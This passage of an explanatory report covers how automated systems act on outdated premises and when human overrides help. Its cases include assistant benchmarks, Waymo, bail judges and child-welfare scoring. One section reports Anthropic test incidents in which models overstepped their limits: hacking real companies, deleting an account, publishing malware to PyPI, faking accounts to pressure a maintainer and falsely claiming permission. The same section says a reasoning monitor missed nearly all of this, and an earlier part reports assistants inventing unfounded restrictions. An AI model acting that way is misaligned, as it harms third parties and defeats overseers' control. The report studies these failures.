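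When the researchers supplied the exact final requirements along with the old conversation, the model scored 0.549, still far below the 0.778 it scored when given those requirements alone in a single message. Working out what the user now wanted was therefore only part of the difficulty.

### Newer models and unused facts

None of these three papers tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often the best ones still make them. In October, *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems, including versions of Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, on a related skill. Six systems acted as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds. Each world lasted 60 days and contained 24 problems that the assistant had to discover for itself, such as an insurer listing a payment as outstanding when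 a bank receipt showed the user had paid.

Astra resolved 61.6% of the problems, DeepSeek 48.3% and Fable 36.1%. Astra ran in different software from the other five assistants, which may account for some of its lead. In about half of the 2,096 failures, the assistant had obtained all the key facts before the deadline. It might have lost them before it had to act, so the researchers also examined the last input before the deadline in the runs where they had saved it. That input still contained the facts in 35.5% of the failures in those runs.

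Some of the assistants made up premises of their own. After one assistant's request was rejected, it saved a note that it must wait for another record, although the rejection had set no such condition, and it was still waiting days later. Unfounded restrictions like this were the main problem in 18.9% of the failures the researchers classified.

### The Anthropic security exercises

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its past security tests and found that some of its models had broken into real computer systems. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to get into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but not which systems were off limits. They did have internet access, because an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured.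 As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions.

Anthropic eventually found four incidents:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not find the flag on its intended target, and then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account.
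- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, within an hour. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.
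- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, before the company found the Opus 4.6 case, attributed the incidents mainly to the false premise. The models had been told that there was no internet access, so they mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise. Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

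In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and changed its explanation. It found that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence against the premise, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

#### What Mythos 5 made of the evidence

Early in the run, Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet. It wrote that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

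Anthropic later showed the output of each of the model's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. This comparison does not prove bias by itself, because the fresh copies had not read the instruction saying there was no internet access. A model that trusts that instruction has some reason to interpret the same output differently.

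Resampling provides stronger evidence. Anthropic restarted the model from a chosen point in the run, changed what it had just seen, and recorded what it did next. When the restart came just before the model committed to its plan, clearer signs of a real system made it more likely to write that the target might be real, from about 11% of restarts to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of restarts with or without the clearer signs. So the model often acknowledged that the premise might be false and carried on, which the July explanation cannot account for.

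The model abandoned the original plan when a line in the output made it explicit that the host was on the public internet, but in 22% of restarts it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic also tried inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder. It stopped in 90% of restarts if it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

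#### How the other models differed

The research model investigated at length before concluding that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. It classified 31% of the evidence it gathered as signs of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model classified 66% that way. Its decision to stop, which Anthropic had welcomed in July, was partly luck. When the company replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. But in another test, Anthropic offered the model a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In runs that started from the point where its target disappeared, the model used the command every time.

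Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, assumed the company had agreed to take part, and did not ask for new permission when its target changed. When asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

| Model | What it took to be true | What stopped it in Anthropic's tests |
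|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | the internet it had reached was simulated | usually, a direct statement that the host was real, or a scope reminder it had only just read |
| Research model | the internet was a sealed copy | a statement, inserted into its own reasoning, that the situation was real; a way to end the task without penalty |
| Opus 4.7 | the company was real but part of the exercise | a note from the operator forbidding access |

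Opus 4.7 acted against the company in 69% of restarts, and more evidence that the company was real lowered this only to 67%. A notice on the company's system denying access lowered it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. Each model therefore responded to different information, and an overseer who corrected only the statement about internet access would have done little to stop Opus 4.7.

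#### Replications and possible causes

To compare more models, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than in a fixed test because an automated tester was trying to provoke such actions. Whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had written that the situation was at least partly fake, which was true. The results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what any of them would do on a real network.

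The problem also occurs outside security work. Anthropic gave the models ordinary programming tasks that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in almost none.

A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning accepted the same premise and flagged only about 1% of the actions in the original incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the rest of the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

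Anthropic could not find a single cause. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. The company had also prepared impossible training tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it worried they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A version trained with more tasks designed to teach such limits averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

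Mythos 5 also overstepped its limits in a similar exercise for which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately enabled internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain its behaviour there. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

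Anthropic has commissioned an independent investigation of its own four incidents from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate from this investigation. It assessed part of an August report and relied on that report alone. The explanation of the incidents given here is therefore Anthropic's own, although the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis of that case.

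### Three ways of missing a changed premise

A system may act on a false premise because it lacks the information that would correct the premise, because it has the information but does not use it, or because it interprets the information in whatever way lets it finish the task. All three can lead to the same action, so telling them apart requires a test.

| Failure | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
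| Lacking the information | supply the missing fact and run the task again | the database agent that never looks at the new column names |
| Having it and not using it | ask about the fact directly, then set a task that depends on it | Gemini 3.1 Pro on requests that assume an outdated fact |
| Interpreting it in favour of finishing | show the same evidence to a copy with no task to finish, or offer a way to stop | the research model that took the internet for a sealed copy |

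The remedies differ too. In follow-up experiments with OptionWorld, supplying missing facts was enough to fix some of the failed tasks. Reminding an assistant to act could restart its work, but later steps still missed the deadline. Giving Mythos 5 more evidence mainly changed what it wrote about its situation and had little effect on what it did.

One run can contain more than one of these failures. Opus 4.7 lacked information about whether the company had agreed to the attack. It could have asked or stopped, but it made an assumption that let it continue. In Anthropic's replays, it questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. An agent that can look things up is partly responsible for the information it lacks, unlike a sepsis alert with a fixed list of inputs.

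### Good averages and unplanned situations

A system can perform very well on average and still fail when its surroundings change. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) also reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

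The car that tried to get around the patrol cars had presumably detected them, so it may have misinterpreted them. Drivers can usually go around a stationary car, but a patrol car holding back traffic signals them to stop, and here the premise that the road ahead was open was no longer true.

Both the low crash rate and the failure at the closure can be real, because an average gives each condition a weight equal to how often it occurs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles in all conditions. A driverless car has 0.17 in ordinary traffic but 100 in unexpected closures, which make up one mile in 10,000. Its overall rate is:

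0.9999 × 0.17 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.18

That is 82% below the human rate, even though the car is a hundred times as dangerous as a person in a closure. The average would hardly change if the car were only ten times as dangerous there, or no more dangerous than a person. Measuring the danger in closures would require examining them separately, and even 270 million miles may include few closures of any particular kind.

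The 82% figure also covers only injury crashes. If the cars in the November closure hurt nobody, as Waymo reported, their mistakes would not change that figure, no matter how many cars drove in.

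## Whether human overrides improve machine decisions

A person can override a machine when they know that a premise it is acting on no longer holds. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the best-known example, from a 1954 book by the American psychologist Paul Meehl. A table of past behaviour shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for injuries, so its estimate is still 90%, but anyone who has seen the professor would put the chance near zero.

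The broken leg is an example of outside information, which is relevant to the decision and known to the overseer but not available to the system. Meehl accepted that experts might notice such information, but his book's main finding was that formulas predict at least as well as experts in nearly every comparison.

These two claims are compatible. Suppose Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 of 100 Fridays, and the broken leg explains one of the ten Fridays he stays at home. A formula that always predicts he will go is right 90 times. An observer who overrides it only for the broken leg is right 91 times. A second observer overrides it for the leg and also on ten more Fridays because Glotz looks tired, which makes no difference to whether he goes. He goes on about nine of those ten, so this observer is right only about 83 times.

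To beat the formula, an observer should override it only when Glotz is more likely to stay at home than to go. The odds start at nine to one that he will go, so the new evidence must be more than nine times as likely on a Friday when he stays at home as on a Friday when he goes. A plaster cast easily meets that standard, but few other clues do.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

One of the earliest comparisons concerned parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, and gave him one point for each favourable fact. He then compared these scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the Illinois parole board.

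| Who made the prediction | Correct about men expected to keep parole | Correct about men expected to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the score gave a prediction for every man.

Later studies mostly agree. Recht cites a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons between experts and mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of the comparisons, and the two were within about five points in 48%. Experts did substantially better in fewer than 6%. In a second meta-analysis, of 48 comparisons, statistical methods did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

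Recht argues that the rules win almost by definition because of how Meehl set up the contest. The expert and the rule receive the same machine-readable data and choose from a short list of possible outcomes. Both are scored on their average performance, using a measure chosen in advance.

Under those conditions, the best possible prediction is a statistic. Let S(*p*, *y*) be the cost of predicting *p* for a person whose outcome *y* turns out to be 1 or 0. People with the same inputs *x* get the same prediction. If *n_x* of the *N* people have inputs *x*, and a share *q_x* of those have outcome 1, then:

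average cost = Σ over *x* of (*n_x*/*N*) × [ *q_x* S(*p*(*x*), 1) + (1 − *q_x*) S(*p*(*x*), 0) ]

For each group, the best prediction minimizes the expression in square brackets, which depends on the people in the group only through the rate *q_x*. With squared error, (*p* − *y*)², the best prediction is *q_x*. For Glotz, predicting 0.9 every Friday gives an average squared error of 0.09, while predicting 1 gives 0.10. An expert with the same inputs can do no better than predict these rates, and a table of past cases will come close to them if the future resembles the past.

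Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the choice of measure determines the best procedure. Meehl had anticipated experts' objection that a particular case is different, and wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word." He proposed counting how often an expert had been right when making this objection, and ignoring it if the expert still did worse than the table.

### Which conditions fail when the problem changes

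The broken-leg case violates the condition that the expert and the rule have the same data. Adding a column for injuries could restore that condition, but this approach works only for changes that people have thought of, and a new kind of change is usually missing from the model when it first matters.

A change can also make past data a poor guide to the future, as when a new virus makes the earlier rates *q_x* out of date. Recht says that if new cases are completely unlike the old ones, the expert and the rule are both stuck. This seems too pessimistic about experts. In March 2020 a doctor had no table of outcomes for Covid-19, but knew that a virus causes it and that antibiotics do not kill viruses. Recht himself points out that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within years.

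The list of outcomes may also become incomplete, as when "sepsis" no longer implied a bacterial infection. If the objective changes, the rule may still have the lowest average loss under the old loss S, but this no longer shows that its decisions are better.

After any of these changes, people can still collect cases, agree on a new measure and compare the averages, so Meehl's demand for a track record remains reasonable. But it is much harder to meet, because such changes are rare and each may be unlike the last.

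### Merchants who adjusted a program's decisions

Businesses can run experiments on overrides more easily than hospitals or courts can. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), a retailer of replacement car parts tested letting its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing.

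This roughly fits the broken-leg example. A mature product has a long sales history, which the tool can use better than a person can. A growing product has a shorter history, and its past sales are a poor guide to future sales. Merchants may know why demand is rising. For instance, a car model may be reaching the age at which a part wears out.

In a later experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, instead let merchants change the sales forecast that goes into a stock-control algorithm, but left the calculation to the algorithm. This raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. Each experiment compared human intervention with automation, and neither compared the two kinds of intervention with each other, so they don't establish that people should correct a machine's inputs and leave the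 calculation alone. Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast need not increase profit, so a study that scored the merchants on accuracy could have reached a different conclusion.

Observational studies of forecasting have mixed results. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones typically helped, especially when large.

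### Bail judges

A study of bail decisions gives strong evidence against most judges' overrides. In the United States, a judge often has to decide whether to release an arrested person before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 such cases, which 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. A program scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

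Some judges override a program simply because they are more lenient. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges dealt with similar defendants. This let the researchers use differences between judges to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

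On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When judges overrode the program, 90% did worse than the program and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

Both groups overrode the program about equally often and used the recorded facts in much the same way. They differed in how they used information that the program lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others also overreacted to vivid events. After police arrested a different released defendant for a serious violent offence, these judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

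These judges had limited opportunity to discover broken legs. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. The report did contain facts that the program did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. An overseer who could talk to the defendant for half an hour might do better, but might also find more misleading clues.

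The law in this city lets judges consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as these affect the risk of misconduct, so the judges could not defend an override by saying that the program had the wrong objective. The study is therefore a fair test of how well the judges predicted misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence.

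### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than a scoring program when it gave them wrong scores. The workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced the program, which scores each report from 1 to 20 using official records about the family. A software fault caused some inputs to reach the program as zeros, so workers sometimes saw a wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

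Workers sent investigators to almost 60% of the families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the other families with displayed scores in that range. The investigators' findings support these choices, since more than half of the investigated families in the first group went on to receive services, compared with 15% in the second.

The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The program marked the riskiest reports for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66% of the marked reports and 57% of those the program had marked by mistake.

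De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call and look up the original records, which still contained the correct values. The workers had also learned the job before the program existed, and people who have always had a score might rely on it more. Most of the errors in the scores were small.

In this case, the workers compensated for faulty inputs while the problem formulation stayed the same. The program would have given the right score if the software had passed it the right data. The study shows that people can resist a bad score when they have another view of the same facts. It is weaker evidence that they would notice if the score no longer measured the right thing.

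### A trial in which workers and the score had different targets

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar program in another American county. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to choose which families to investigate. For about half of the 4,681 children in the trial, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20, which they were free to ignore. The score used past records that the workers could already see to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

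Afterwards, children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), just above the usual 5% threshold. A broader index of harm, which combined six kinds of hospital visit, was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so the gain must have come from choosing different families to investigate.

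Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase, so the workers did not achieve this by following the score. Grimon and Mills analysed the meeting notes and found that teams with the score seemed to pay more attention to family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances. They suggest that the program saved workers the effort of searching through a family's history, so the workers could consider what the new report added to it.

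Another difference was that the score estimated how likely a child was to end up in foster care, while the workers had to decide whether a visit would help. A child can be at high risk and gain little from one more visit, while a family whose situation has just worsened may gain a great deal. Grimon and Mills think the workers took this into account, which would mean that the workers used the score, an answer to one problem, as an input to another.

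The trial found no significant effect on removals from home, the program's own target, but it was too small to rule one out, with only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change. If the researchers had judged the workers only by removals, they would have reported no detectable benefit. They also used hospital records, which neither the program nor the child-protection agency had produced.

The trial compared workers who had a program's score with workers who did not. It had no group in which the program decided alone, because that would have been legally and practically impossible. The trial showed that the score improved workers' decisions, but it could not test directly whether workers' overrides improved the program's decisions. Grimon and Mills estimate from statistical modelling that the program alone would have done worse than workers with the program.

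### How to test for outside information

Comparing the accuracy of people and programs cannot reveal whether the people have outside information. An expert may know one valuable fact and make poor use of all the others. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, therefore devised a test that looks for the information itself. For doctors who decide whether to admit patients, it has three steps:

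1. Find pairs of patients who are identical, or nearly so, on every input that the program uses.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, then count the errors in the resulting data. Repeat this many times.
3. Compare the real decisions with the swapped ones. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the program's inputs, swapping should not make the decisions systematically worse.

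The test is whether P(*y* | *x*, *d*) = P(*y* | *x*), where *d* is the doctor's decision. If the two sides differ, the decision contains information about the outcome that no program could extract from *x*.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard score for these patients uses nine facts, including blood pressure and pulse, but not whether they take blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, and their decisions were right for 55%. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would arguably have been better by the usual standard. It would have been right for 60% of patients and caught 98% of those who needed hospital care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

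The test still showed that the doctors used information beyond the nine facts. The researchers matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine. In most pairs, the doctors treated both patients the same way or both patients had the same outcome, so swapping the decisions made no difference. In 42 pairs, the doctors admitted the patient who turned out to need care and sent home the one who did not. In two pairs, they did the reverse. A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

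The test becomes harder to interpret when decisions change the outcomes. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied this at Georgia State University, where advisers helped students using a program that flagged those at risk. In a randomised trial of 1,037 students, those who received this more intensive advising were more likely to graduate within six years. The researchers asked how much of the advisers' work depended on facts the program lacked. One adviser, for example, learned that a student's medical condition made it hard to walk far, and helped plan a timetable with classrooms close together.

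Schechtman and colleagues say that an action shows this kind of expertise if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of outside information, and it helps more because of the circumstances that information describes. A course in which everybody gets top marks would fail the third condition. They prove that no one can establish all three conditions from records of inputs, actions and outcomes alone, because an adviser with this expertise and one without it could leave statistically identical records.

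They then ran a version of the swap test on 20 types of action. Five types were related to students' grades or re-enrolment in ways the recorded inputs could not explain, and these five made up 67% of the advisers' actions. Three of the five were associated with worse grades. The advisers may have spotted students whose troubles were not in the records, or their advice may have done harm. A fourth, recommending a timetable, was associated with re-enrolment, but students who already plan to return are more likely to ask for a timetable. The advisers' notes often mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances, which supports, but does not prove, the view that they were acting on information missing from the records.

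### When outside information changes the best action

Even when a person clearly has information that the machine lacks, it may not be worth asking for. A doctor may have good reason to raise the estimate of a patient's risk from 40% to 60%, but if the hospital admits everyone above 10%, the decision stays the same. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) defines boundary regret, which counts human information only when it changes the best action.

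Let *h* be what the person reports, and let *a_x* be the action that the machine would choose from its inputs *x* alone. With *u* for the objective, as before:

BR(*x*, *h*) = max over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *y*) | *x*, *h* ] − E[ *u*(*a_x*, *y*) | *x*, *h* ]

The first term is the best score available to someone who knows both *x* and *h*. The second is the score from keeping the machine's action despite knowing *h*. If the machine's action is still best, the two terms are equal and boundary regret is zero.

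Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average boundary regret over everything the person might report. Before anyone asks, the possible updated probabilities must average out to the original one, so keeping the machine's action has the same expected score whether or not somebody asks. Any gain therefore has to come from reports that lead to a different action.

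In a hypothetical case, a patient's record implies a 15% probability of sepsis. A nurse who examines the patient is equally likely to find them looking worse than the record suggests, which raises the probability to 24%, or better, which lowers it to 6%. As in the earlier examples, an early catch scores 9 points and sending no alert scores 0. A needless alert scores −1 when staffing is normal and −3 when the ward is short of nurses.

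| | Looks worse (24%) | Looks better (6%) | Average boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal staffing** (machine alerts) | an alert scores 1.40, so keep it: 0 | an alert scores −0.40, so cancel it: 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **Short staffing** (machine stays silent) | an alert scores −0.12, so stay silent: 0 | an alert scores −2.28, so stay silent: 0 | 0 |

The nurse's examination is equally informative about sepsis in both rows. With normal staffing, it is worth 0.20 points per patient because one of the two possible findings moves the probability of sepsis across the decision threshold. When the ward is short-staffed, neither finding does, so the examination is worth nothing for this decision.

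The same result appeared with real X-rays. Shah and colleagues combined a program's readings of 500 chest X-rays with those of five radiologists. They assessed each radiologist on five conditions, giving 25 combinations, and treated the majority view of the other four as the truth. They then varied only the penalties for errors.

| Costs of errors | Decision threshold | Average correlation between added information and boundary regret | Strongest disagreements with zero boundary regret |
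|---|---|---|---|
| Misses and false alarms cost the same | 0.50 | +0.48 | 11% |
| Misses cost five times as much | 0.17 | −0.05 | 28% |
| False alarms cost five times as much | 0.83 | −0.11 | 97% |

"Added information" is how much a radiologist's reading improved the program's predictions, and the "strongest disagreements" are the 10% of cases in which the two differed most. When false alarms and misses were weighted equally, the radiologists who added more information also tended to add more value. When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily as misses, the program rarely gave a probability close to 0.83, and only 7 of the 25 combinations had any case with boundary regret above zero. The last correlation is based on those seven alone.

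This affects which images a hospital should have its radiologists review. When they could review only a fifth of the images and all errors counted equally, choosing images by expected boundary regret improved the average reward by 0.164, compared with 0.092 when choosing by expected information. When false alarms counted five times as much as other errors, no practical method gained as much as 0.003. These figures depend on estimated probabilities, and simulations showed that systematic errors in those estimates can make boundary regret appear where there is none.

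### An overseer who rejects the objective

Boundary regret assumes that the person's information changes only the probabilities. Shah and colleagues state that the set of actions and the scores must stay fixed when the person reports. But an overseer who notices that the problem has changed often has information that changes the available actions or the scores.

Suppose the ward is short of nurses but the alert still uses the scores for normal staffing. It goes off for the patient with a 15% probability of sepsis. The nurse in charge agrees with that estimate but cancels the alert because nobody is free to respond. Using the earlier figures for this patient, cancelling loses 0.50 points under the scores for normal staffing but gains 1.20 under the scores that now apply. An evaluation that used the normal-staffing scores would record this good override as a mistake.

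The swap test has a similar limit. It could find no outside information about sepsis in the nurse's decision, because she had none. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test addresses only accuracy. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that hotline workers may trust a risk score and still not follow it, because the decision to investigate depends on more than risk.

Studies that score people against a fixed measure therefore cannot credit an overseer who rightly rejects that measure. This is a serious gap in the evidence, but any judge or merchant with a poor record could use it as an excuse by claiming to have pursued a better goal. The bail judges cannot make that claim because the law fixed their goal. The merchants cannot easily make it either, because profit already includes most of what a retailer wants from its stock. In both settings, people often intervened wrongly because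 they saw exceptions that did not exist, so the main problem was not automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

Meehl's reply also applies to claims about the objective. If an overseer says that the machine's target no longer fits, others can later check how often such claims proved right. They would need to choose a measure broader than that target before seeing the results, as Grimon and Mills did with hospital admissions. But an overseer may meet only a few real changes of problem in a career, which makes skill hard to tell from luck. Even with ten such cases, someone tossing a coin would be right about at least seven 17% of the time.

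### Overrides during an actual change

None of these field studies was designed to test overrides before and after a change in the problem itself. The experiments with merchants come closest because they include products in their growth stage, which differ from established ones, although the retailer's objective was still profit for both. Only 521 (3%) of the 17,476 products in the later experiment were in the growth stage, according to a web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues. An average over all products would therefore be little evidence of how merchants perform when conditions are new.

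The pandemic could have tested whether human overrides help when the problem changes, but it also interrupted the research. Grimon and Mills mention another trial of a child-protection program that had too little data to detect effects on children, partly because of Covid-19. The bail data end on 16 March 2020, when the city temporarily stopped using its algorithm. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts the following month, a human override during a real change, but the published alert counts cannot show whether patients were better off without the alerts.

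## What an overseer needs in order to notice that the problem has changed

The University of Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because nurses noticed the surge and reported it, and the hospital had the authority to turn the alerts off. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that overseers are effective only if they have the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to choose an action and carry it out, and intentions that fit the role. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

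These conditions apply to any kind of oversight, but each is harder to meet when the machine may be solving the wrong problem. For example, an overseer may be able to correct a single answer but have no way to change the problem the machine is solving.

### Power over more than one answer

Sterz and colleagues suggest a stop button for a factory robot. For a program that assesses university applications, they think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report faults to the program's supplier. If the problem has changed, reporting the fault matters more than disregarding a single recommendation, because the same fault affects every other application.

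England's exam regulator, Ofqual, faced a changed problem in 2020, when Covid-19 stopped students from sitting their exams. It used an algorithm to standardise grades according to each school's past results. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU institutions' privacy authority), about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

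Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for interventions that only seem to make a difference. Some advisers in Polish job centres had little more than these. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

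### Access to facts outside the formulation

An overseer who sees only a system's inputs, output and explanation is limited to the system's own formulation of the problem. Li and colleagues' proof about automatic monitors also applies to a person who reads only the record. An explanation does not remove this limit, because the program computes it from the same inputs. Two patients with the same recorded data get the same score and the same explanation.

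An explanation can still help someone who has information it doesn't contain. If it shows that an antibiotic order raised the score, a doctor who has seen that nearly everyone on the Covid ward is getting antibiotics can discount the order.

The EDPS warns that explanations usually cover routine decisions and may not reveal when a system is unfit for an unforeseen situation. Explanations can even make decisions worse. In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, which the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, and chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation. Other research it cites found that explanations can reduce overreliance, especially when the task is hard and the explanation is simple, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the design.

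A biology laboratory provides a clearer example of facts an overseer needs from outside the system. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed scientists testing AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, the agent had to decide from video data when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. A simple rule counted the leg as swinging if it moved faster than 20 millimetres per second. But these labels make sense only while the fly is walking, because a grooming fly also moves its legs. The task therefore needed a second file showing when the fly was walking. An overseer who saw only the leg speeds could confirm that every label followed the rule, even during grooming, when the labels were meaningless.

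Another agent in the laboratory had to compare how fast a group of flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly was typical, so the answer was close enough to pass the test. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The scientists discovered the substitution only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

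Giving overseers everything the system records is impractical. In a test Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words, to answer which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few signs that would let them recognise a failure in time to act. For the flies, one such sign was a plot of the left and right legs, and choosing it required knowing that these should move alternately when a fly walks.

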